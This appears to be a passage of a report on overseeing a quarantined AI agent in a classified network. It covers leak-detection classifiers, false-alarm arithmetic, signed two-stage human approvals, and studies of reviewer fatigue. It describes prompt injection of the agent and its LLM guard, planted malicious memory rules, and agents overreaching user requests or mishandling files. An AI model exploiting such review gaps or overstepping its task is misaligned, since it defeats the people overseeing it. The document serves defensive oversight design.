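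Kyrre Wahl Kongsgård's doctoral thesis dealt with leaks between isolated military systems. According to the University of Oslo's summary (2017), existing systems rely on users to mean no harm and always choose the right label, and the thesis offers methods that predict the label from the text instead. A related paper, *Data loss prevention based on text classification in controlled environments* (Kongsgård, Nordbotten and colleagues, 2016), covers leaks in which someone has summarised or rewritten the secret text. The system records which documents enter a closed environment and uses them to judge the sensitivity of any document created there, which improved the detection of wrongly classified documents after such rewriting. Kongsgård and colleagues (2017) demonstrated the approach on a real collection of classified and unclassified documents, and warned that naive versions of learned filters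 are open to manipulation.

The closed environment fits the enclave best of all these ideas. The team already logs which files the agent opens, so the guard can compare an output with those few files instead of with a general notion of what secret text looks like.

### Tests of language models in 2025 and 2026

Recent tests have used language models to do the same sorting. Some of the strong older results turn out to depend on secrecy markings left in the documents. *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification* (Zainab, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) used US diplomatic cables that WikiLeaks had published. A weighted word list sorted the raw cables into sensitive and non-sensitive with 99% accuracy, but it had mostly learned to spot the markings that many cables contained, such as a "(C)" for "confidential" at the start of a paragraph. On 16,000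 cables with the markings removed, accuracy dropped to 86%. The lower figure is the relevant one for an agent's output, because there is no reason to expect such markings in it.

BERT, a small language model from 2018 that can be trained to sort text, reached 89% on the same cables. Almost all of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. The word list missed 13.6% of sensitive cables and BERT missed 13.3%. The precision and recall that Zainab and colleagues report imply that the word list wrongly flagged about 14% of the non-sensitive cables and BERT about 8%. BERT also processed only the first 256 word pieces of each cable, or roughly 200 words, so it would miss the second half of a full page from the router team's agent. A team that installs such a filter needs to cut pages into pieces short enough for it to process.

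In other tests, classifiers sort documents into several levels, so which errors matter depends on where the output is going. Sariçiçek and Dener trained a larger classifier that was right about 96% of the time on 901 test cables. It labelled 15 of the 66 SECRET cables as CONFIDENTIAL and none as UNCLASSIFIED. A guard using it would have released almost a quarter of the SECRET cables to a network cleared for CONFIDENTIAL material and none to a public network. With only 66 SECRET cables in the test, the true rate of release to a public network could still be as high as about 4%.

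Their classifier was also unstable. They trained it three times from different random starting points, and one copy scored 87% and another 98% on the same test cables, although the copies had scored similarly during development. A team therefore has to test the exact copy it will install. Sariçiçek and Dener also found that the words influencing the results included names and topics such as "Qaeda", "disarmament" and "Brezhnev", which could go out of date as quickly as a handmade list.

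In *Artificial Intelligence for Derivative Security Classification*, a September 2025 report from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Gelbard and Hamilton got weaker results on declassified US government papers. Their best model found just over 70% of the TOP SECRET documents. They caution that they had little training data and that the human labels were uncertain.

All these models were trained to sort documents. A general chatbot with written instructions is easier to set up, but it may raise far more false alarms. Dobrovolskyi gave four commercial models from 2025 the same instructions and the same 250 safe documents. Claude Opus 4 wrongly flagged 22% of them, Claude Sonnet 4 33%, GPT-5 49% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 63%. Newer models may well do better. A smaller, locally run model that Dobrovolskyi had trained for the task flagged 2%, though it had the advantage of being trained on the test's own categories,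 partly with artificial documents. Two reviewers rechecked a sample of 200 documents from this test and a second one, and the smaller model's accuracy on that sample was 91%, below its 95% on the main test.

A local model suits a guard because sending a page to an outside company to ask whether it is secret would already be a leak. Larooij and Graus (2026), in *To Redact, or not to Redact?*, had the same concern about government papers awaiting release under freedom-of-information laws. They used a small local model to find sentences about internal deliberations, which US agencies may withhold. When its instructions called for step-by-step reasoning and included examples based on earlier errors, the model had higher recall than previous classifiers, meaning it found a larger share of the sensitive sentences.

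A language model in the guard is open to prompt injection. The team can limit the damage by letting the model answer only "hold" or "no objection", and by not letting it release a page that another filter has held.

### Why nearly all alarms are false

Suppose the team's dirty-word list flags 90% of outputs that leak secrets and 5% of outputs that don't. If five of 10,000 outputs leak secrets, the guard catches 4.5 of them on average. It also flags 5% of the other 9,995, or about 500, so fewer than 1% of the outputs it flags contain a leak.

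In general, if a share *p* of outputs are leaks, and the guard flags a share *d* of leaks and a share *f* of the rest, then the share of alarms that are real is

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

With *p* at 0.0005, false alarms far outnumber real ones unless *f* is tiny. For half of the alarms to be real, the team would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.045%, over a hundred times lower than the assumed 5%. With the rate still at 5%, catching every leak would raise the share of real alarms only from 0.9% to 1.0%.

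The same calculation with measured rates gives similar results. The table assumes that the filters would perform the same on the agent's outputs as on their test documents, which is uncertain.

| Filter | Leaks flagged | Harmless outputs flagged | Leaks caught in 10,000 outputs | False alarms | Real alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The team's list (assumed) | 90% | 5% | 4.5 | 500 | 0.9% |
| Weighted word list (Zainab and colleagues) | 86% | 14% | 4.3 | 1,390 | 0.3% |
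| BERT (Zainab and colleagues) | 87% | 8% | 4.3 | 810 | 0.5% |
| Specially trained local model (Dobrovolskyi) | 100% | 2% | 5.0 | 200 | 2.4% |

The 100% in the last row comes from only 100 confidential documents, which were most likely easier to recognise than real leaks. The assumed 5% false-alarm rate is not especially high. Three commercial leak-prevention products had rates of 23%, 36% and 64% in a healthcare test by Kaliappan and colleagues, which Sariçiçek and Dener describe.

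Over 25 days, the team's list produces about 20 false alarms a day and one real alarm every five or six days. A reviewer can check 20 held pages a day, but will see about 111 false alarms for each real one. The real one may be a paraphrase that looks much like the false alarms.

The team could reduce false alarms by holding a page only if both the list and BERT flag it. If the two filters made their errors independently, the pair would raise about 40 false alarms in 10,000 outputs instead of 500, and 9% of alarms would be real. But the pair would catch only 3.9 leaks, and the number missed would more than double, from 0.5 to 1.1. The errors would not be independent, because both filters react to the same telling words, so the false alarms and the catches would probably both be higher. It would be safer to hold everything the list flags and use BERT only to decide which held pages the reviewer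 sees first.

Extra information about a document can help a filter more than rereading its text. According to Sariçiçek and Dener's review, Hart and colleagues built a filter for company secrets that at first wrongly flagged 87% of documents from outside the company. Adding a second stage that used extra information about each document cut that rate to below 0.1%, while the filter still missed fewer than 3% of secrets. Distinguishing two pages about the same routers is harder than distinguishing a company's documents from unrelated ones, but the enclave's log of opened files provides similar extra information.

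### Harmful instructions in ordinary words

The calculation so far covers only leaks. Five of the 10,000 outputs carry an attacker's instruction but contain nothing on the dirty-word list. For example, "Turn off remote management on these eleven routers" contains no codename or secret, whether an honest agent or an injected one wrote it. The guard flags such outputs no more often than harmless ones, so on average 4.75 of the five pass.

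A page that passes the list is therefore much less likely to contain a secret. About one in 19,000 outputs that pass is a leak, compared with one in 2,000 before the check. The check does not change the chance that a page carries an attacker's instruction, which remains one in 2,000, so a reviewer who takes "no problems found" as a general sign of safety is mistaken about that risk.

Adding suspicious commands to the list would not help much. The agent's job is to recommend router changes, so an entry such as "turn off" would make the guard hold a large share of its legitimate recommendations, and an attacker could word an instruction differently to avoid the list.

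The team can do better by checking a record's consequences instead of its wording. When the agent sends a record, a program on the operations network can look up which routers the change would affect and hold the record if the change would cut a base's last connection. This extends the range check in GCSB's table, which tests whether each field has a permitted value, by making the permitted values depend on the current state of the network. Engineers have to think of each harm in advance and write a rule for it, so unusual attacks will still get through. A page of free text has no fields to look up, so the guard can't help the reviewer judge whether the page's advice is safe to follow.

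## Carrying out the human review, from held output to action

Suppose that, according to the bulletin, the flaw is in the routers' remote-management service, which engineers use to change settings over the network. The agent recommends adding a rule to a firewall, a device that passes or stops network traffic according to an ordered list of rules. The new rule would block access to the service on the eleven affected routers for everyone outside the engineers' management network. The agent sends this recommendation as one of its usual short records, with the action "block at the firewall" and the urgency "today".

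The guard finds nothing wrong with the record but holds it anyway, because the team set the guard to hold every recommendation until a person decides on it.

### Two approvals for one output

One release reviewer could sign the record, and the operations network could treat that signature as permission for everything that follows. But the signature would then have to settle both secrecy and integrity, and few people can judge both. A specialist in the enclave's restricted files may know little about firewalls, and a network engineer may have no clearance for the files that the record might reveal. The team therefore needs two approvals, each with its own signature:

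| | "May be disclosed" | "May be acted on" |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the record reveal anything that the operations network may not have? | Is this change right for the network as it is today? |
| Competent person | Someone who knows the restricted files and the rules on their secrecy | An engineer responsible for the network |
| Place and time | In the enclave, before the transfer | On the operations network, after the transfer |
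| Main evidence | The record, the log of files the agent opened, earlier releases | The maker's notice, the live inventory, the firewall's current rules |
| What the signature covers | The record and its destination | The exact command and the limits on its use |

The disclosure decision has to come first, inside the enclave, because a disclosure is permanent, whereas an engineer can remove a bad firewall rule. The record remains a proposal on the operations network until an engineer gives the second approval.

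Government rules on data transfer mostly concern the first approval. Under the Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for data transfers* (2026), a trustworthy source must review, authorise and digitally sign all data before it leaves a SECRET or TOP SECRET system. A control revised in September 2026 limits trustworthy sources to people and systems that the organisation's chief information security officer has verified and authorised. A machine may therefore approve an export, but a signature under these rules does not show that anyone has judged the action wise.

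The US military may also give AI a larger role in decisions about secrecy. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) reports on a trial that began in October. A memo on the trial attributes "dysfunction" to outdated classification and declassification procedures. If the router team used an AI system to approve disclosures, that system would have to be separate from the agent, or an injected model could approve its own outputs.

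### Who may approve a disclosure

US rules for defence contractors describe the human reviewer in more detail. The Defense Security Service, which became the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) in 2019, supervised contractors' classified computers. It used the term "trusted download" for releasing less secret information from a more secret computer. Its *Trusted Download* reserves this job for a "knowledgeable user", a subject expert who has had training in the risks and is very familiar with the relevant classification guides, which list what is secret and at what level.

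Later documents call the procedure assured file transfer and the person who carries it out a data transfer agent. DCSA's *Data Transfer Agent (DTA) Authorization Form* has space for three signatures. A manager requests the authorisation and agrees to have staff move data from classified to unclassified systems only when absolutely necessary. The candidate confirms that they attended training and accepts responsibility for following the procedure. A security officer then certifies that the candidate has demonstrated extensive knowledge of the classification guides. According to DCSA's *RMF FAQ* (2018), even people who only carry data from a less classified system to a more classified one count as privileged users. By that standard, anyone who loaded bulletins into the enclave by hand would need the same privileged status as the person who releases its outputs.

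The router team could use much the same form for its disclosure reviewer. But the head of network operations, rather than a security officer, should certify the engineer who approves actions, and the form should name the equipment that the engineer may change.

Much of the public detail about US practice comes from documents that no longer apply. The dates below come from the FAQ and from DCSA's *NISP Cybersecurity Office (NCSO)*, the agency's current page for contractors:

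| Document | Status |
|---|---|
| National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (DoD 5220.22-M), the contractors' rule book | A federal regulation, 32 CFR Part 117, replaced it on 24 February 2021 |
| *Trusted Download* | Out of date, because it implements the 2006 edition of that manual |
| ODAA Process Manual, on approving contractors' computers | The DAAPM replaced it on 1 January 2018 |
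| Assessment and Authorization Process Manual (DAAPM) | DCSA now directs contractors to the DAAG instead |
| DCSA Assessment and Authorization Guide (DAAG) | Current |

The Defense Security Service's *DSS Assessment and Authorization Process Manual* (2018) had an appendix on assured file transfer. DCSA supplies the newer DAAG through a system for contractors or on request, so outsiders cannot easily check how much of the old procedure survives. Some of it seems to, since the authorisation form lists the same five file formats as *Trusted Download*: plain text, HTML web pages and three image formats.

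US requirements for guards are also changing. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), issued on 12 June, rescinded the two earlier presidential documents on the security of national security systems. It made the director of the National Security Agency responsible for setting requirements for cross domain solutions, through an interagency committee, and for testing products before approval. It also gave the committee 90 days to review all its existing policies. A team buying a guard in the US should check which requirements are in force.

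### Reading the output before disclosure

The Defense Security Service's procedure is old but still a useful public account of the steps. The reviewer normally converts a file to one of the five simple formats before reading it, so that the review covers what will actually leave. Drawings and slides must first be examined in the original program, where the reviewer ungroups the objects and moves them aside, because conversion merges the layers and the reviewer can then no longer remove a secret label from under a picture. In word-processor files, the reviewer also looks for comments, tracked changes and hidden text. The version for Unix computers also requires the reviewer to assume that any unintelligible data is as secret as the system it came from.

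The only method the procedure labels "SAFE" is to print the document, review the paper copy and scan it into the less secret system. Printing and scanning remove hidden data but not an attacker's instruction in the visible text.

The procedure lets the reviewer read as little as 20% of a large printed product but requires a complete reading of electronic files. Sampling is a poor idea for an agent's output, because a reviewer who reads a random fifth of a long report's pages will miss an attacker's instruction on a single page four times out of five. Reading everything is realistic only if the outputs are few or short, because a reviewer's attention is limited.

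The firewall record takes seconds to read, so the disclosure reviewer spends most of the time comparing it with other material. The reviewer first confirms from the enclave's log that the agent opened the bulletin and the equipment inventory but no restricted files. The reviewer then checks what the operations network has received recently to catch aggregation, as with the two pieces of network advice that together revealed the date of an exercise. Finally, the reviewer checks the rules for the destination. The Australian Signals Directorate points out that some data marked for release to foreign partners may be suitable for some foreign systems but not others.

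Review is harder when the author is an AI agent. A reviewer can ask a human analyst why a report mentions a certain base, and the analyst could lose a clearance for lying. An agent's answer would be no more trustworthy than its output, so the reviewer has to rely on the log for evidence.

Responsibility also shifts to the reviewer. The Australian guidelines hold human users accountable for the data transfers they perform, and the agent's output has no human author to share the blame. The team can partly compensate by naming an analyst as the owner of each task it gives the agent. The analyst can explain the task and which files the agent needed, but not why the agent wrote a particular sentence.

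The reviewer can now release the record, reject it, or hold it while someone with more expertise looks at it. The reviewer can also correct it, but an edited record counts as new and has to go through the guard's filters from the start.

### Showing what the receiving system will read

A reviewer sees a file only as a program displays it, and the program that opens the file after release may interpret the same bytes differently. A GIF file, for example, can contain several images. The Defense Security Service warned that one image viewer did not display all of them, so a reviewer who relied on it could have released a secret image along with a harmless one.

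ATO Pathways' *Application Layer Gateway (ALG) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* reproduces a US rule on human review for gateways that are part of a cross domain solution. The gateway must show the reviewer the data in its native form, as the program that created it would display it, and then wait for the reviewer's response before doing anything with the data.

That works well enough for a document that people on both sides will open in the same program, but not for a command, whose effect depends on the machine that receives it. Many firewalls check their rules from the top down and apply the first match, so a new rule may block traffic at the top of the list and do nothing at the bottom. A rule can also refer to a group of routers by name. If the group has eleven members in the enclave's copy of the inventory but forty on the live network, a reviewer in the enclave would approve the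 rule for eleven routers and the firewall would apply it to forty.

The engineer therefore has to see the rule as the firewall will interpret it, which is possible only on the operations network. A program there uses the team's templates to turn the record into a command. It shows the engineer the command with actual addresses in place of names, the rule's position in the list, and the rules around it. Where possible, this program should interpret the command with the firewall's own software, because a separate interpreter might interpret some unusual commands differently.

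### Signing the exact bytes and sending them

After the reviewer has seen the right item, a digital signature can prevent a different one from taking its place. The signing program calculates a hash, a short number that depends on every byte of the message, and combines it with the reviewer's private key to make the signature. The receiving system calculates the hash of the message it receives and uses the matching public key to check the signature against it. If even one byte of the message has changed, the check fails.

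A one-byte change can make a firewall rule cover far more addresses than intended. Suppose the management addresses of the eleven routers are all in the block 10.40.8.0/24, which the team uses for nothing else. A block ending in /*n* contains 2³²⁻ⁿ addresses, so this one has 256. If a faulty program cut off the last character, the rule would end in /2 and cover over a billion addresses, a quarter of all IPv4 addresses. Checking a signature on the exact command would reveal the error, but checking one on the summary "block remote management on eleven routers" would not.

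Any filter that rewrites an item, such as the conversion to plain text, therefore has to run before the reviewer reads it. Once the item is signed, filters may only pass or stop it. Some should still run then, and the US gateway rule forbids letting a reviewer bypass them. For manual exports from SECRET and TOP SECRET systems, the Australian Signals Directorate requires both signature validation and a keyword check of all text. Anything that fails a security check stays in quarantine until someone reviews it and decides whether to release it.

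The disclosure reviewer signs the firewall record together with an identification number and the name of the operations network, so that nobody can use the approval to send the record elsewhere. The guard validates the signature, the one-way link carries the record across, and the operations network validates the signature again.

The Defense Security Service had a manual equivalent for files on a disk. The user write-protected the disk, confirmed that it contained only the intended files and ran a program to compare them with the originals. Under its Unix procedure, a tape with any unintended data counted as classified and could not be used for a trusted download again.

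Each transfer also needs a log entry for later audits. The Australian guidelines recommend recording who authorised the transfer, what data moved and between which systems, and when, why and how it happened. The signature helps establish who authorised the transfer and what data moved, because it ties a particular reviewer's key to particular bytes, but it cannot show that the reviewer understood the data.

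### Deciding whether to make the change

On the operations network, the engineer sees a command to block connections to the remote-management service at 10.40.8.0/24, except those from the management network. The engineer finds the router maker's notice without using any link in the agent's output. The notice confirms the flaw and recommends restricting access to the service. The live inventory lists eleven routers of the affected model, all in that address range, and no existing firewall rule blocks these connections.

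*A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), a design for the Brazilian armed forces, similarly requires human approval for any recommendation that could affect operational or weapon systems. The agent must supply a justification that the human can trace to the data sources the agent consulted. This saves the engineer time, but an injected model can choose which sources to cite, so the engineer should also consult at least one source that the agent did not select.

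A good test is whether the engineer could have proposed the same change from the trusted evidence alone. If so, the agent has saved the team a search, and the decision does not depend on trusting it. If the only reason for the change is the agent's own explanation, the engineer should reject it or investigate further. An agent's good record on harmless bulletins is weak evidence of what it does after reading a hostile one, so it does not justify the benefit of the doubt that a human colleague with an odd suggestion might deserve after years of good advice.

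If the maker has not published anything yet, the engineer could have the firewall record connections to the service without blocking them while someone calls the maker.

Before signing, the engineer tries the command on a copy of the firewall's configuration, using a record of the past week's traffic. This dry run shows that the rule would have blocked 77 connections, all from a program that backs up the settings of the eleven routers every night. The maker could not have known about this program, and the agent had no record of it. The engineer adds an exception for the backup program and repeats the dry run, which now shows no blocked connections. Because the record covers only a week, it could easily miss a program that connects once a month.

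### Limiting what an approved change can do

The engineer's signature should authorise this change and nothing more. The team can achieve this by having the engineer sign a set of values,

*A* = (*H*(*c*), *H*(*s*), *d*, *t*₁, *t*₂, *n*),

where *c* is the command, *s* the firewall's current list of rules, *d* the identity of the firewall, *t*₁ and *t*₂ the start and end of the period in which the approval is valid, and *n* a number that the network controller accepts only once. The controller runs the command only if the signature is valid and all the values match.

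If a colleague changes the firewall's rules in the meantime, *H*(*s*) no longer matches and the approval lapses, as it should, because the dry run tested the command against the old rules. The time limit, perhaps half an hour, and the single-use number prevent anyone from reusing the approval next month, when the same block of addresses may contain other equipment. For the same reason, the team should not offer a button that approves all future changes of the same kind.

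After the engineer signs, the final command, including the exception the engineer wrote by hand, goes through the program that holds any change that would cut a base's last connection. The program can also enforce other fixed policies, such as a ban on changes that lock the engineers out of the management network or affect more than twenty devices. The engineer cannot override this check, just as a reviewer cannot bypass the filters in a cross domain gateway. If a policy turns out to be wrong, the team changes it through a separate procedure, not under the pressure of an urgent request.

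The team then makes the change in two stages. The first approval covers a single, lightly used router. If all is well an hour later, the engineer signs a second approval for the whole block. At each stage, the firewall returns to its old rules after ten minutes unless the engineer confirms the new ones, a feature that some network equipment already has. If the change locks the engineer out, the engineer can't confirm the new rules, so the firewall restores the connection automatically.

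Suppose the rule does cut off traffic the team needs, and the engineer notices during the first stage. One router is disrupted for ten minutes, which is 10 router-minutes. If the team had changed all eleven routers at once, with no automatic restoration, and had taken two hours to find the cause, the disruption would have been 11 × 120 = 1,320 router-minutes. Staging is much less useful against harm that isn't immediately visible. The engineer would probably confirm a change that weakened the network's defences without disrupting traffic.

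Some actions cannot be undone, such as erasing the only copy of a router's settings. Others can technically be reversed but have lasting consequences, such as cutting off a base's communications for ten minutes during a rescue. The team should require a second qualified person to sign off on both kinds. That person has to start from the evidence rather than the first engineer's conclusion, or the second signature will add little. The team should list these actions in advance and have the policy program enforce the requirement, regardless of the urgency the agent assigned to the record.

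### When the privileged system is a weapon

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is the main US policy on human judgment in weapons. It requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it also requires testing. According to Breaking Defense, senior officials review autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but the department can waive these reviews for urgent military need.

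The directive does not require a person to approve every strike, and it permits autonomous weapons that meet its conditions. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes the directive's description of these weapons as able to "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A Defense Department official made the policy sound stricter in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, saying that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The official also said that responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool rests with the operator and the chain of command, not with the software.

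On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, but as of early December the department does not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text remains the latest public statement of the policy. In June, a Senate committee endorsed a draft bill that would write the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. NOTUS points out that the bill does not specify what that judgment would look like.

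The directive excludes autonomous cyberspace capabilities, so it would not govern the firewall change. It is less clear whether it applies to a quarantined agent that proposes targets. CSIS argues that software which selects targets and directs force should count as a weapon system in its own right. But even the definition CSIS proposes covers only systems that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. It would seem to exclude an agent whose proposals wait for an operator's signature, even if the operator barely looks at them before signing.

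The military's own procedure therefore has to specify what the operator checks. NOTUS reports that early in the war in Iran, US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that was labeled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. An operator who checked a proposed target only against that label would have found nothing wrong. Approving a strike that an agent recommends should require current evidence from outside the enclave and a second qualified person, and the approval should cover one target for a short time. A strike cannot be reversed, and there is usually no small first stage that would reveal a mistake.

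## How much a reviewer can check before attention fails

Two people examined the firewall change closely. But the agent returns 400 outputs a day, nearly all of them harmless, so a reviewer spends most of the day correctly approving them. People who answer many similar approval requests tend to look less closely at each one, a decline known as approval fatigue. If it goes far enough, a reviewer's signature is no longer evidence that they checked the output.

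### The experiment with 1,053 testers

In August 2026, when it made auto mode the default in Claude Code, Anthropic published a large test of how well people review an agent's commands. Outside auto mode, Claude Code shows the user a permission prompt before it runs most commands. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so the dangerous command could not run.

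The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The classifier in auto mode, an AI model that allows or blocks each action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also counted the commands on which the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole comparison:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
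| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people. Anthropic does not give the number of testers in each group. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been approving prompts quickly from the start, in which case fatigue explains less of the drop than it seems to. Fatigue also cannot explain why testers approved about five in six dangerous commands early in a session.

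In Anthropic's usage data, users approve 97% of single permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. The 97% is weak evidence of inattention by itself, because most commands are harmless and a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly all of them. Users may also reject plans more because of taste than concern about safety. Still, the gap suggests that people pay more attention to a plan than to another command in a long series.

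Many users stop reading permission prompts altogether, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep working, so a tool should not treat them as evidence of trust. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had switched to automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files.

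### Whether trained reviewers would do better

The router team's reviewers have some advantages over the testers. They are responsible for a real network, while a tester had little to lose if a command wrecked a practice environment. The prompts also interrupted the testers, who had come to write code. A release reviewer knows the equipment and has no other task during the review.

Other differences make the reviewers' job harder. The commands in the experiment were clearly dangerous and not written to persuade, whereas an attacker's recommendation on the return channel can look exactly like an honest one. Such recommendations are also much rarer, at one output in 2,000.

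Anthropic commissioned the test and has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells the product that contains the classifier. This casts more doubt on the classifier's 89% than on the professionals' 13.6%. A company can tune a classifier to the kinds of danger it has in mind, but it would have to choose very obscure commands to make over a thousand professionals look this bad. The 13.6% is therefore a serious warning, though not an estimate of what a trained release reviewer would catch.

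*VERIFICAGENT* (Nguyen, Desai and colleagues, 2025) reports contrary evidence from a small trial of agents that write lessons from past tasks into a lasting memory. The researchers tried to plant 60 malicious instructions in that memory, one at a time. Two automatic filters stopped 47, and human reviewers found and removed the other 13 during a routine memory check. One of the 13 was a rule never to ask permission before deleting old versions of files.

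Those reviewers' only job was to find bad entries, and each one was a short rule that looked obviously wrong to someone who knew office software. Both conditions made detection easier. The sample is also small, so at 95% confidence, 13 catches out of 13 are compatible with a miss rate (the share of bad items that a check lets through) of up to about 21%.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a result between these two. People without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Those who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. Overreaching actions were common, at 39%, and people did better when they could picture the harm. In this group, 21% approved a public post announcing that the user was travelling, while 88% approved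 an unrequested call to the airport.

For another group in the same study, a model approved eight harmless actions and left the other ten, including all seven bad ones, for people to review. This group blocked only 53.9% of the bad actions. Cutting the number of requests from 18 to 10 evidently did not make reviewers more careful, although neither number is large enough to tire a person much.

General training may not help much. UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity training programs don't prevent employees from falling for phishing scams* reports no significant relationship between recent annual security training and whether employees fell for fraudulent emails. What people check seems to matter more. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They felt confident but missed silent defects because they ran generic checks instead of looking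 for evidence that would expose the fault. For the router team, looking for such evidence would mean opening the maker's notice to see whether it recommends the change, rather than confirming that a record looks complete.

### Long watches and rare targets

Psychologists have studied this kind of work since the 1940s, when the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators missed signals. Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer move around a blank clock face, one step a second, for two hours. The pointer jumped two steps twelve times in each half-hour, and the volunteers had to press a key each time. They missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each later half-hour. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises the research since then as showing that detection gets worse as the watch gets longer and the signal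 gets rarer. The comparison with release review is loose, because an output stays on the screen until the reviewer decides, while a double jump was gone in a moment.

People also miss more targets when targets are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers search artificial images of baggage for target objects. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* calls this prevalence effect very robust and notes that trained radiologists and security officers show it too.

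*Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a test that gave radiologists the same cases at two different cancer rates. Researchers first slipped 50 cases with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, and readers missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, where half had cancer, they missed 12%. The conditions of ordinary screening kept the readers from using all of their expertise.

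The team's injected outputs are twenty times rarer than the rarest targets in the baggage experiment. The closest figure for such rare targets comes from a game that imitates airport screening. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players had to remember 78 kinds of illegal item, so they may have missed some because they were unfamiliar with them.

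Part of the effect is a sensible response to the odds. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics of such decisions, separates how well people can tell bad items from good ones from how much evidence they demand before they object. A reviewer who wants to keep the total cost of errors down should reject an output when

*L* > ((1 − *p*) / *p*) × (*a* / *b*),

where *L* is how many times likelier the evidence would be if the output were bad than if it were harmless, *p* is the share of outputs that are bad, *a* is the cost of a needless rejection and *b* is the cost of a miss. With one bad output in a thousand, the first factor is 999. If a miss costs a thousand times as much as a needless rejection, the slightest sign of trouble justifies a rejection. If the reviewer treats the two errors as equally bad, the evidence has to favour "bad" by 999 to 1, which it almost never will. A reviewer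 hears complaints about a delayed output within the hour and may never hear about a miss, so in practice the second attitude tends to win. The team can push back by making rejection cheap, for instance by not requiring a written justification.

Mind wandering seems to be another cause. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls in 1,420 displays. The T appeared in 10% of displays for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the displays, the program asked whether the person had been thinking about the task. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses in the group with rare targets. If that holds for rarer targets and for written text, breaks and varied work should help more than reminders to be careful.

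*Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018) describes the experiment closest to release review. Participants did a simulated clerical job that involved 300 emails with sensitive personal information. Attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails, so each participant in the 1% group received only three. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. Sawyer and Hancock conclude that an automatic filter that removes most attacks makes people worse at catching the rest, which they call a prevalence paradox.

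The filter is usually still worth having, as the baggage figures show. Suppose 100 of 1,000 items are bad. People who check them all miss 16% of the bad items, so 16 get through. If a filter first removes 91 of the bad items, nine remain, which is about 1% of the items left. People miss 30% of bad items when they are that rare, so about three get through. The filter does harm only if it raises the miss rate by a larger factor than it cuts the number of bad items.

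According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to help people find rare targets, including searching in pairs and forcing slower responses. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also raised the number of false alarms. That result is one argument for adding seeded test items, which are harmless imitations of bad outputs, to a review queue.

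### The staffing sum

Reviewing 400 outputs a day at three minutes each takes 20 hours. Three minutes is enough to read a short record and look at the log of opened files, but not to do anything like the engineer's work on the firewall rule. If every output also needed a separate three-minute approval for action, the total would be 40 hours.

Suppose the team limits review sessions to Mackworth's half-hour and gives each reviewer four a day, with other work in between. A single round of approvals would then fill 40 sessions and need ten reviewers on duty. Because the enclave runs every day and people work five days a week, the team would have to employ 14 reviewers, plus cover for holidays and illness. One reviewer working eight hours without a break would have 72 seconds for each output.

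In a timing study by Nguyen and colleagues, experienced annotators needed about 72 seconds per memory entry with a spreadsheet, and 8.4 seconds with a tool that highlighted doubtful phrases and let them accept an entry with one click. At the faster speed, 400 outputs would take 56 minutes. But the detection test was a separate exercise, so nobody knows how many of the 13 planted instructions the annotators would have caught at that speed. Nguyen and colleagues also warn that an agent producing thousands of memory entries a day would quickly exhaust its reviewers.

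The next table applies the measured catch rates to the five injected outputs the agent produces in 25 days and the 73 it produces in a year. None of these rates comes from release review, so the table is more useful for showing how much the number caught depends on the rate than for predicting that number.

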